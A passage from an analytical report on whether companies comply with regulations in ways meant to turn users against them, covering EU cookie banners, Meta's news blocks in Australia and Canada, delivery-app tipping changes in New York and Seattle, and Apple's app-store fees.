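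The law seems to protect users from some tracking. In January 2025, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular sites from ten countries for *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a study funded by Google. About 73 per cent of the sites showed a banner to visitors from Germany and Spain, compared with 37 to 46 per cent elsewhere. The sites made about half as many connections to trackers when visited from the two EU countries. On 36 sites that the researchers tested by hand in Germany, there were 48.5 per cent fewer of these connections when they ignored the banner than when they accepted, so the banner was more than a formality on those sites.

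### Did companies want people to resent the law?

Kollnig (2023) argues in *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* that a considerable share of cookie banners "aims to misinform and frustrate internet users" about the GDPR. If this is right, banners may be the largest case of strategic compliance so far. But Kollnig supports the claim only by citing one legal article about the advertising industry's consent framework, and presents no evidence of what any company intended.

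A simpler explanation is that companies design banners to win consent, because consent lets them track people and earn more from advertising. Singh and colleagues assume this motive, so their results can't independently confirm it. But the two explanations predict different designs.

| Feature | If companies want people to resent the law | If companies want consent | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
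| Accepting | Slow, because everyone should be annoyed | Quick | No site in the 2019 UK audit hid the accept button |
| Refusing | About as slow as accepting | Slower than accepting | Harder on 61% of EU banners in 2025 |
| Wording | Blames the law | Presents cookies as a benefit | 30% used positive framing in 2020 and 2% negative; nobody counted mentions of the law |
| Hidden tracking | No reason for it | Continues without valid consent | 44% of EU sites with banners set cookies before any choice in 2025 |
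| Repeat requests | Everyone gets them | Mainly people who refused | Not measured |

The ease of accepting is the best evidence for the simpler explanation. A company that wanted people to hate the law would have little reason to make accepting easy, since most users probably accept on sites where refusing is hard. Yet companies put the burden almost entirely on people who try to refuse. The hidden tracking also fits the simpler explanation, because it brings in advertising income but can't make users resent the law when they never see it.

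The evidence on wording is weaker and comes from *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?* (Santos, Rossi and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the text of 407 banners on popular English-language sites. The most frequently mentioned purpose was improving the "user experience", and the positive wording included promises of the "best" experience. The few negative messages mostly warned that parts of the site might not work without cookies. This reads like an attempt to persuade visitors to accept cookies. But the researchers were looking for misleading descriptions of what cookies do, so they might not have recorded a line such as "EU law makes us ask you this".

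Consent banners seem to have become more intrusive, but that doesn't show whether companies were trying to turn people against the law or to get their consent. In 2018, only 7 per cent of the banners in the sample by Utz and colleagues stopped people from using the site. By 2025, 49 per cent of EU banners covered more than 60 per cent of the screen, according to Singh and colleagues, though the two studies measured different things. Many early sites treated continued browsing as consent, so it did not matter if visitors ignored the banner. A site that needs a click has a reason to put the banner where people can't ignore it. Nouwens and colleagues found that participants ignored a non-blocking banner far more often than one that blocked the page, although among those who answered, about the same share accepted with either type.

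*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) notes that IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, created the shared framework that many banners use to record and pass on consent. Utz and colleagues describe the framework as an attempt to reduce the number of consent requests. That aim suggests it was not a plan to annoy people, although it also produced notices that burdened them by asking them to approve up to 400 companies.

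Some bad banners may have no strategy behind them. Kancherla and colleagues found that Wikipedia was among the sites that sent people to their browser settings or to opt-out links on other sites, while the World Health Organization and the Internet Archive told people to get in touch. None of these organisations depends on targeted advertising or has an obvious reason to want people to dislike the GDPR, so neglect or confusion is more likely. Kollnig says that developers often don't know how to comply, which weakens the case that they are trying to frustrate people.

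Shared tools probably spread bad designs further. In the study by Dimova and colleagues, more than half of the sites that used a consent platform in 2018 relied on the same free tool, Cookies Consent. Even in 2024, only 13.39 per cent of its banners had a reject option, compared with 55.16 per cent for Cookiebot, a more comprehensive paid service. Sites that choose a free tool may differ in other ways, but a small site that installs one can easily end up with a poor banner it did not design.

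Compliance also varied with what regulators did. Dimova and colleagues found that reject options were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and in those with more enforcement cases (0.42). Website owners who wanted advertising income might add a reject option because violations had become riskier, and those who had been confused might add one because they now knew what to do. The response of a company that wanted to discredit the law is harder to predict, because it might add the reject option and then find another lawful way to annoy people.

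A company could still have mixed motives, making refusal difficult to protect its income while also welcoming complaints about the GDPR. The banner would look the same either way, so only internal documents or testimony could show whether the second motive affected the design. Without such evidence, advertising income explains most of what the audits found, and neglect explains much of the rest.

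Many banners also don't count as strategic compliance for the simpler reason that they break the law. A site that records consent before the user has clicked anything cannot credibly claim that it complied.

### How a law can lose support without a plan

A website that makes refusal difficult gets more consent immediately and keeps its advertising income. Unlike the company in the earlier model, it benefits even if the law is not repealed and its rivals do not cooperate. It adds very little to users' total annoyance, and if people blame the law, the site suffers even less from that annoyance.

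When thousands of sites make the same calculation, people meet burdensome banners almost everywhere online. Sites could avoid much of this burden by tracking less or by making it as easy to refuse as to accept. But users see only the same kind of interruption on one site after another, and they may reasonably conclude that the law requires it. The law can lose support this way even if no company intended it.

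None of these studies asked users whom they blamed, so it is unclear how often people draw that conclusion. The closest evidence comes from the 40-person experiment, where participants mostly criticised the design of the pop-ups. But they lived in the United States, and the researchers had asked about their privacy choices without mentioning who was responsible for the pop-ups. Kollnig says that misinformation about the GDPR encourages a "negative and dismissive mood" towards public authorities, but gives no survey data. The audits therefore provide strong evidence that companies created an avoidable burden, which they could do without planning to attack the law, but much weaker evidence about how far that burden damaged the law's reputation.

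The same reasoning only partly applies to AI. An annoying consent banner can earn a website money by getting more people to agree to tracking. A chatbot that repeats a disclosure above every reply gets neither permission from the user nor extra advertising income. If an AI developer chose such a design, caution, convenience or copying could still explain it, but the commercial motive that best explains cookie banners would not.

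## How did regulators and lawmakers respond to consent banners?

Authorities tried to make banners fairer, to regulate the industry system behind them, to replace them with a browser setting and to change the law that requires them. Fines led many sites to make refusing easier, but banners also became more common. By December 2026 the EU had not changed the law, and its governments had rejected the proposal most likely to make banners rare.

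### Fines for making refusal difficult

In October 2020 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published new guidelines and a recommendation on cookies. Sites had to make refusing as easy as accepting and treat a visitor who did nothing as having refused. The CNIL (2026) has kept the second rule in its current recommendation. Websites had until the end of March 2021 to adapt. The CNIL then carried out 125 online checks, ordered 94 organisations to comply, and closed the cases once they did.

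France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, went straight to fining the largest companies. In January 2022 it fined Google €150m and Facebook €60m and gave them three months to change their banners, according to DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022). Google's users needed one click to accept cookies and five to refuse them. Facebook's users could also accept with one click, but to refuse they had to click, scroll and click again, the law firm Reed Smith notes. The CNIL reasoned that people expect to reach a website quickly, so making refusal slower pushes them towards accepting.

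Reed Smith thought the CNIL had based the fines on its estimate of the advertising revenue each company earned from people who would otherwise have refused. If so, that was a good basis, because a company has no financial reason to make refusing take extra clicks if it must give up the revenue they bring in.

The CNIL could act alone because it was applying the French version of the ePrivacy Directive. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator would normally have taken charge, because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. The CNIL's action still led Google to announce a new banner for the whole EU in April 2022 and Meta to make similar changes outside France, Dimova and colleagues report.

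Other French websites seem to have followed. In archived pages examined by Dimova and colleagues, 16 per cent more French sites had a reject option in March 2022, and a further 22 per cent had one by September. With only 81 French sites in the sample, the size of the increase is uncertain, but they found no similar increase after the CNIL published its recommendation or after the grace period ended. French site owners apparently responded more to the fines, or to Google's new banner, than to guidance.

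In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, sent informal complaints to more than 500 websites that used OneTrust, a large supplier of banners, before filing any formal ones. Dimova and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the sites had fixed their problems by August. noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that month, so many of the fixes must have been partial.

Three sets of measurements cover this period. Dimova and colleagues tracked the OneTrust banners. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites research by Berens and colleagues on reject buttons and says the French fines probably caused the increase in these buttons. For *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), staff at the French regulator CNIL monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France and counted the cookies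 that other companies placed or read before the visitor did anything.

| What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Banners with accept and reject buttons on the first page | 15% (2021) | 48% (2022) |
| OneTrust banners with a reject option | 33% (March 2021) | 47% (December 2022) |
| Popular French sites with more than six third-party cookies before any choice | 24% (January 2021) | 12% (August 2022) |
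| Popular French sites with no third-party cookies before any choice | 20% (January 2021) | 29% (August 2022) |

None of these comparisons had a control group, and fines alone do not easily explain the differences between countries. France had imposed €645m in cookie fines, and 42 per cent of its banners had a reject option by September 2024. Slovakia, with no recorded cases or guidance, reached 43 per cent. Denmark, which also had no recorded fine, had the highest share at 61 per cent. Dimova and colleagues suggest that strict regulators influence websites in other countries. If they are right, comparing countries understates what the French fines achieved.

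A site may also ignore its own reject button. In September 2025 the CNIL fined a subsidiary of the fashion retailer Shein €150m. When people clicked "Reject all" on the site's banner, the site still placed new cookies and kept reading old ones, according to the CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025). On the same day the CNIL fined Google €325m over advertisements in Gmail and cookies placed when people created an account. Google had six months to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports.

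Some sites also discourage refusal with cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse or ask them to pay. Visitors may therefore have a strong reason to accept cookies even if they can refuse with one click. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) describes cookie walls as a growing practice that is lawful only if people can still choose freely. *Using Salient Object Detection* found walls that demanded payment on 6.3 per cent of EU websites, compared with 0.7 per cent in the first study of such walls, though the two studies sampled different sites.

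Banners became more common despite enforcement. Dimova and colleagues detected one on 22 per cent of the sites in their sample in 2018 and on 36 per cent in 2024, perhaps because more site owners had learned that they needed consent. People could refuse more easily, but they also had to answer more often. In a CNIL survey of the French public in June 2022, 39 per cent said they refused cookies. The CNIL did not report whom they blamed for the banners.

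### The framework behind the banners

Fining websites one at a time leaves in place the tracking infrastructure they share. In a February paper, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) argued that regulators who concentrate on the wording and design of banners miss this infrastructure.

The main case against the infrastructure behind consent banners concerns IAB Europe, the trade body whose consent framework many banners use. The banner software stores a visitor's choice in a short code called a TC String, which advertising companies read to find out what they may do with the visitor's data. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority decided that this code was personal data and that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it. The authority also found that the framework broke the GDPR in several ways, fined IAB Europe €250,000 and demanded a plan to fix the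 framework.

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that the code can be personal data and that a trade body can share responsibility for it, though not automatically for what advertisers later do with the data.

On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but agreed with most of its substance and upheld the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for how the framework records people's choices, but not for the advertising auctions that follow.

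The case established that an organisation can be liable for a template that others use, which matters because shared tools had helped to spread poor banners. Its practical results are less clear. The framework survived, the fine was much smaller than Google's, and the appeal took more than three years. IAB Europe did tighten the framework in 2023, barring advertisers that used it from citing "legitimate interest" to personalise advertisements without consent. A year later, its own audits still found many consent tools falling short, according to *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel.

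Regulators have mostly not acted against the companies that supply banners. Dimova and colleagues estimate that three of these companies, including Google, had about 60 per cent of the market in 2024, although their figure for Google is an upper limit. They found little sign that suppliers had responded to enforcement. Website owners made most of the improvements, even though some suppliers offered tools for testing which design won the most consent. Dimova and colleagues therefore want the law to hold suppliers accountable too, so that a regulator could improve thousands of banners through a few companies.

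### A single answer from the browser

People would have less reason to resent consent requests if they could answer once. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced Do Not Track, a setting that signalled to every website that the user did not want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026). No law obliged companies to respond. After Microsoft switched the setting on by default in 2012, advertisers could also argue that it no longer expressed the user's own choice. The web standards group working on it closed in 2019.

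The European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding in the late 2010s, as part of a reform of the ePrivacy rules. Dachwitz says industry resistance defeated it. Germany later created a legal framework for "consent managers", services that store a person's choices and pass them on to websites. At the last moment, the digital ministry let websites ignore them. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner had certified just one.

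Browsers can also block tracking without asking anyone, but companies work around the blocks. Safari and Firefox began to block or isolate other companies' cookies between 2018 and 2020. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a review of 255 research papers, reports that trackers responded by setting cookies in the name of the site being visited. Nearly 90 per cent of websites now have such tracking cookies, and code from outside companies sets almost all of them. These workarounds are one argument for a signal that companies are legally required to obey.

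California's privacy rules require businesses to treat Global Privacy Control, a browser signal launched in 2020, as a valid objection to the sale or sharing of a user's data. The browser sends the signal with every request it makes to a site. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2m to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

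The biggest browsers did not offer the signal themselves, so most people needed an add-on or a different browser. California's Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) requires browser makers to include an easily found setting that sends an opt-out signal, starting in January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The Act addresses the two weaknesses of Do Not Track, since browsers must offer the signal and websites are already required to obey it. Its effect on tracking is still unknown.

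The same signal would have a different effect in the EU. Californian businesses may generally sell or share an adult's data until the person objects, so the signal bars them from doing so. In the EU, a site already needs consent first, so the signal would mainly stop sites from asking people who had already decided.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two laws under the name Digital Omnibus. One amended the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. The other, which is still a proposal, contains the cookie reform and would change the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other data rules.

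Bruegel describes four main changes to the cookie rules in the Commission's text:

- Websites would no longer need consent for a list of low-risk purposes.
- People could refuse with a single click.
- After a refusal, a site would have to wait six months before asking again.
- Websites would have to respect choices that people had set in their browser or another program, although news media could ignore these signals and keep their banners.

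The Commission's proposal openly cited user annoyance, acknowledging "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", as the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes it. Bruegel reports that simpler consent accounted for a large part of the savings the Commission expected for consumers and businesses. In an earlier statement, which White quotes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission also wanted legal clarity and "enhanced data availability to businesses".

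The proposal shows that irritation with banners helped prompt the revision it sets out, but not whom the public blamed for the banners. The campaign group noyb says that banners have become "the symbol of what is perceived as excessive EU regulation", though the group attributes most of the frustration to the industry's own designs. This is the group's impression, but it describes the misplaced blame that a company would hope for if it complied in order to discredit the law.

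The Commission expected half of private websites and 80 per cent of public ones to need no banner under its plan. Bruegel points out that these figures include sites that need none today. They also count websites rather than visits, and the sites people use most may be the ones whose owners still want to track them.

### Repair or retreat?

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the present banners. Those who want to loosen the consent requirement blame the law. Mathilde Fiquet, an adviser to the European Publishers Council, called the directive's consent article "the root of the problem" in The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. On this view, lawmakers made sites ask an often pointless question, such as whether they may count their visitors, and should now remove it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues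 that new exemptions would probably not be enough, because the authorities that read the GDPR so broadly would read the exemptions narrowly.

Many privacy groups see the wider package as an attack on protections that companies never properly respected. In a March paper, EDRi (2026) argued that changes affecting fundamental rights need a full legislative proposal and an impact assessment, not a simplification package. It accepted that reducing manipulative requests and making refusals last were legitimate aims. Fewer banners would not necessarily mean less tracking, since a site that no longer needs consent for a purpose can track users for that purpose without asking.

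Privacy groups that disliked much of the package wanted to keep the browser signal, and 19 of them campaigned for it in September 2026 under the slogan "Kill the cookie banner". Dachwitz reports that academics from across Europe had written an open letter supporting it that June. Economic research by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, cited by Bruegel, also gives the idea some support, finding that people would be better off if they could set their preferences for all sites at once.

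Companies that depend on advertising opposed the signal. The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), in a joint statement with other business groups, supported tackling cookie fatigue but wanted the signal deleted. It also wanted companies to be able to rely on legal grounds other than consent, and objected to the six-month wait. The media group Bertelsmann, in its position paper *Digital Omnibus*, said the proposals threatened the funding of digital media and would not reduce consent fatigue. According to noyb, Google circulated a paper claiming that online advertising would come to a standstill without banners. noyb replied that people could still have consented to individual sites, and that news media were exempt.

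The companies reasonably object that a browser that handles everyone's consent would gain power over every website that needs it. Google owns both the leading browser and a huge advertising business. Bruegel favours central settings but shares part of this concern, warning that browser makers who profit from personal data could make refusing consent confusing in browser settings too.

EU governments sided with the signal's opponents. Germany, France and Poland pressed for its removal, and a compromise text of June 2026 dropped it. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text leaves cookie consent in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page's content. After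 a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany thought three months was enough and voted against the text, as did Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Parliament could still bring back the signal. Its members have submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal as a whole.

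Companies lobbied against the change that would have spared people most of the banners, which is some evidence that they valued banners for the consent they produced. If they had designed banners to make people hate the law, they should have seen the Commission's proposal as a success, because it cited people's annoyance as a reason to change the rules. However, Lewiatan and its partners also used cookie fatigue to argue for weaker consent rules while opposing the signal that might have relieved it.

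## Have companies used withdrawals and fees to turn users against a law?

Companies have several times cut off a service or added a fee and told users that a law was the reason. Facebook (now Meta) did so in Australia in 2021 and in Canada from 2023. Delivery apps did so in New York and Seattle in response to minimum pay rules for couriers. Apple attached fees and warning screens to other ways of buying and paying for apps on iPhones. All these companies opposed the rules, but that doesn't show they were trying to turn users against them, and the internal documents that have come out mostly suggest other aims.

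### Facebook in Australia

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to vote on the News Media Bargaining Code, the first law anywhere to make platforms such as Google and Facebook pay news outlets. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would pick one side's final offer. The code would bind only platforms that the treasurer designated.

On 18 February, a week before the final vote, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. It said in its announcement that the proposed law had left it a choice between complying and dropping news, and that it had chosen the latter. It also took down the pages of hospitals, emergency services and charities as the country was launching its Covid vaccinations, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Deliberately Caused Havoc in Australia to Influence New Law, Whistleblowers Say*, published in May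 2022. Facebook said the removal of those pages was inadvertent.

After five days of disorder, the government agreed to soften the bill. Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider any existing deals between the platform and publishers and give the platform a month's notice. Mediation would come before arbitration. Facebook restored the news and signed deals with several publishers. The Journal reported that a year later Australia had still not applied the law's most onerous provisions to the company.

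The Journal's article drew on documents and testimony that whistleblowers had filed with American and Australian authorities. The whistleblowers alleged that Facebook had deliberately used a broad and sloppy process for taking down pages, to gain as much leverage over Parliament as possible. One of them, quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Whistleblower Complaints Shed Light on Facebook's 2021 Content Ban in Australia*, said it was clear that this was "not us complying with the law, but a hit on civic institutions". Other people familiar with the company's thinking said executives knew that the process would probably remove government pages.

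Meta denied this. It said it had meant to spare government pages but that a technical error had prevented it from doing so, and it called any suggestion to the contrary "categorically and obviously false".

The emails are harder to dispute. Minutes after the Australian Senate approved the weakened bill, Campbell Brown, the head of partnerships who had pressed for an aggressive approach, wrote to her team, "We landed exactly where we wanted to." Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, praised the "thoughtfulness of the strategy" and the "precision of execution".

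These messages are strong evidence that Facebook blocked news to change the bill and believed it had succeeded. They do not show whether it meant to block hospitals. "Precision" is an odd word for an operation that had blocked fire services by mistake, but Sandberg may have been thinking of the negotiations. If executives expected the process to block public services and went ahead anyway, they would have been reckless, but the whistleblowers allege something worse.

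Facebook also did not need Australians to blame the bill. A minister whose health department loses its Facebook page during a pandemic wants the page back quickly, whoever the public thinks is responsible. The Australian case therefore suggests that disruption can help a company by putting pressure on lawmakers directly, which the earlier model did not include. This works best when a government regularly uses the service to reach people.

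Meyers (2025), in *Why tech firms should not stoke transatlantic tensions*, is less worried about such withdrawals, noting that companies have often reversed them, as in Australia, or found that they made little difference. But Facebook ended its Australian block after winning concessions, which suggests the tactic worked. That success may not last, because when Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers, the government responded by announcing plans to charge large platforms that refuse to pay for news.

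### Meta in Canada

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. The Act requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations, and only Google and Meta are large enough to qualify. Both companies called it a "link tax" and threatened to remove news. Google then agreed to pay C$100m a year until 2029 in return for an exemption. Meta carried out its threat, and by 9 August 2023 it had blocked Canadian and foreign news for users in Canada.

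The best measurements of what followed come from a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the group compared news outlets' social media activity in May and June 2023 with the same weeks a year later:

- Canadian outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43 per cent across the five main platforms.
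- Of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting anywhere.
- Canadians were seeing news posts about 11 million fewer times a day, an estimate that relies on American data about how many views each like or comment represents.

Local outlets in smaller places lost the most engagement. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the six months before and after the block. Engagement with local outlets fell by 89 per cent in rural areas and mid-sized cities, and by 48 per cent in large cities. The block does not explain the whole drop, because several big owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the same time. But rural outlets had few alternatives, with fewer than 5 per cent active on YouTube or on TikTok by 2025.

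In the Observatory's July 2024 survey of 1,463 adults, only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block, and 70 per cent of Facebook users said they still used the site for news. Some of these users were seeing screenshots of articles, which tripled in political discussion groups during the block's first four months. Awareness was still low in the 2026 study. It found that 41 per cent of Facebook users and 26 per cent of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there, while about three in ten believed that outlets could.

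Few users noticed Meta's news block, so it was a poor way to turn them against the Act, if that was Meta's aim. The Observatory describes an outcry among those who did notice, aimed partly at Meta and partly at the Liberal government that had passed the Act. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called on Meta to restore news during a deadly wildfire season, and the public broadcaster CBC and two industry groups filed a competition complaint against the company.

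Canadians kept using Facebook and Instagram as before after Meta blocked news, and Meta avoided payments that had cost Google C$100m a year. So the company had a good commercial reason for the block whether or not it expected Parliament to repeal the Act. No internal documents like the Australian ones have come out, and what Facebook did in 2021 is only indirect evidence of what Meta intended two years later.

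Late in 2026 the Act was still in force, but its future was uncertain. Legree (2026), in *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift away from Online News*, reported that in August the head of News Media Canada, the publishers' association, had seen "zero evidence" that the government was moving away from the Act. In early November Rachel Curran, Meta's public policy director for Canada, told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that Canada-US trade talks would "very likely" resolve the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, took her remarks as a pressure tactic.

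MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes the rumoured deal, under which Meta would allow mainstream Canadian news again and receive an exemption without paying anything under the Act. Meta would also seek licences to use some publishers' articles in its AI products. The report relies on one anonymous official, and the head of News Media Canada doubts it. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss any talks with Meta, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026). A parliamentary committee has advised the government to uphold the Act in trade negotiations.

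The government's 2026 budget included half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalism. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026), a law professor who has long criticised the Act, sees this as a sign that the government has largely given up on making platforms pay. He also quotes an auditor's report on the Google money, in which some recipients said they "made more money before the removal of news", so for them the Act has so far done more harm than good.

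If Meta gets its exemption, it will have won much of what it wanted. But this will be due more to pressure from the American government and struggling publishers than to anger among users, most of whom never learned that the news was gone.

### Is withdrawal a form of compliance?

Facebook imposed the Australian block before there was a law to comply with, so the block belongs with the threats companies make before a bill passes rather than with compliance. Facebook demonstrated its threat instead of only stating it.

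The Canadian case is harder to classify. The Online News Act places duties only on platforms that make news available, so Meta left the law's scope by removing news, much as the tax avoiders in McBarnet's research rearranged their affairs to fall outside a rule. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a critic of the technology companies told a Canadian committee that Meta had chosen to censor news "rather than comply". Both descriptions can be accurate, because Meta may owe nothing under the Act while doing none of what Parliament passed it to achieve.

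Even the claim that Meta has left the law's scope is disputed. In the Observatory's 2024 survey, 36 per cent of Facebook and Instagram users said they had seen news or links to news there in the past six months. The Observatory argues that the Act should therefore apply to Meta. MediaPolicy.ca adds that Meta lets minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day. By 21 November 2026, a legal challenge on this point had been before the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, for 290 days without a decision.

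The condition that the burden be avoidable is also hard to apply. The chatbot company in the first example could remove its six extra notices at no cost. Meta could have kept news only by paying for it or negotiating an exemption. Google's deal shows that an agreement was possible, but Google's search engine depends on links to other sites far more than Instagram does. Meta had long said that news was worth little to its business, and use of its platforms held steady after the block, which supports that claim. Most laws let a company stop offering something that is no longer profitable.

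A withdrawal looks like strategic compliance only when the company could have complied at a cost it would normally accept, but held the product back to make the law look bad. Outsiders can rarely check that cost, which makes it hard to judge Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from users in the EU.

### Delivery apps in New York and Seattle

Delivery apps treat their couriers as independent contractors, so ordinary minimum-wage laws do not protect them. New York City began enforcing a minimum pay rate for couriers of $17.96 an hour before tips on 4 December 2023, after the companies failed to block it in court. City officials estimated that couriers had been earning about $11 an hour on average.

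DoorDash and Uber Eats changed their apps the same day. ABC News' *DoorDash, delivery apps remove tipping prompt at checkout in NYC* and the companies' own notices report that customers would pay a new or higher fee and could no longer tip at checkout. DoorDash let them tip after they had paid and the app had assigned a courier, while Uber Eats made them wait until the food arrived.

The City (2023), a local news site, reported that DoorDash told customers at checkout it had made the changes "in response to" the law, and that Uber said they were "as a result of" it. In a statement on its website, DoorDash (2023) called the pay rate "ill-conceived" and "extreme" and said the rules would force it to raise fees. It also said that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had recommended moving the tipping option.

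The department said it had not recommended the change and called it "entirely Uber and DoorDash's own business decision". When The City asked for evidence, both companies cited a 2022 study in which the department had listed changes to tipping as one way apps might offset higher pay. DoorDash's statement was misleading on this point because the department had described the change as a possible scenario in a forecast, not recommended it.

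The move was also avoidable, since Grubhub, the third large platform, faced the same law and kept tipping at checkout, although it cut its suggested tips from 10–25 per cent to 0–10 per cent. The fees are harder to judge, because a company that passes on the cost of higher pay for tens of thousands of couriers, and says so, is reporting a real effect of the law.

Couriers bore most of the loss from the new tipping screens. *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*, published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026, reports that the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week. By mid-2025 it was $0.76, compared with $2.17 on apps that still asked at checkout. The department put the total loss at $554m. The screens probably caused most of the fall, since tips held steady on the rival apps, though some customers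 may have tipped less because they knew couriers now earned more.

The higher minimum still left couriers better off. Their average pay before tips rose from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour, and weekly deliveries grew from 2.6 million to 3.3 million. These figures come from the department, which enforces the law and was in court against the companies, so it had an interest in showing success. The figures don't show how fast orders would have grown without the new fees, but they do rule out the collapse in demand that opponents of such laws often predict.

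New York responded by requiring apps, from 26 January 2026, to offer a tip before or during checkout, including an option of at least 10 per cent. The rule leaves the rest of the design to the apps, and customers can still choose to leave nothing. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) found that average tips nearly doubled in the four weeks after the change, from $1.18 to $2.29, and found no discernible drop in orders. Tips have not returned to $3.66, partly because the apps have at times suggested smaller tips in New York than elsewhere.

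DoorDash and Uber sued, arguing that the city was forcing them to spread its views about tipping. Judge George Daniels refused to block the tipping law in January 2026, writing that it would "advance the city's goals of enhancing cost transparency" (CP24, 2026). An appeals court also declined to suspend it (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Denies Injunction In DoorDash, Uber Tipping Law Dispute With NYC*, 2026). By August the trial court had dismissed all their claims except the one about compelled speech (Mealey's, *Dismissal Mostly Granted In DoorDash, Uber And New York City Tipping Law*, 2026).

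The case produced the best evidence of motive. The companies conceded that they removed the checkout prompt partly to serve their economic interests, according to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026) reports that the companies moved the prompt to make the upfront cost of a delivery seem lower after the fee increase.

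That explanation fits the apps' design. A company that wanted customers to feel the law's full cost would have kept the tip at checkout and let the total rise. DoorDash and Uber took the tip out of checkout, which protected their orders at the couriers' expense. Some couriers saw the move as revenge, and it did make the law look worse to the people it was supposed to help. But only the companies' messages blaming the law are better explained by an attempt to discredit it than by an attempt to sell more meals.

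Seattle's minimum-pay law took effect in January 2024, and DoorDash added a $4.99 charge to each order, which it called a "regulatory response fee". The surcharge experiments suggest that listing the charge separately may have spared DoorDash some of the blame. With that name, DoorDash also showed customers a political message blaming the law each time they ordered.

Seattle's law seems to have worked less well than New York's. DoorDash reported a sharp fall in orders. In *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025), An, Garin and Kovak found from drivers' trip records that the law raised base pay per delivery but that tips fell. Regular drivers also completed fewer deliveries, so their monthly earnings did not change. The study cannot separate the effect of the higher pay from the effects of the fee the companies chose to add and of the fee's name.

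The discontent reached the city council in 2024, when its president, Sara Nelson, proposed cutting the minimum rates. The delivery companies supported her, as did some restaurants and drivers who had lost work. The bill stalled without a final vote, so the law stayed in place. Of all these disputes, Seattle's comes closest to strategic compliance, because the companies added a visible charge, labeled it in a way that blamed the law, and soon afterwards campaigned to weaken that law. But the law did raise their costs, and no public document shows whether they set the fee to recover those costs or to win the campaign.

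### Apple's app store

Apple has long taken a commission of up to 30 per cent on digital purchases in iPhone apps. A law and a court order threatened that income. The DMA required Apple to allow rival app stores in the EU and to let developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. In the United States, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, won a court order in 2021 that stopped Apple from banning links to outside payment pages.

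Apple announced its response to both in January 2024. In the EU, developers who chose the new terms would owe a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, beyond the first million. The fee would apply even if the user got the app from another store, so the developer of a popular free app could owe Apple a large sum. Tech Newsday's *Apple's malicious compliance with EU regulation angers developers* (2024) warned that users would face higher prices and fewer apps. People who followed a link to pay elsewhere, or who installed a rival store, also had to get past warning screens.

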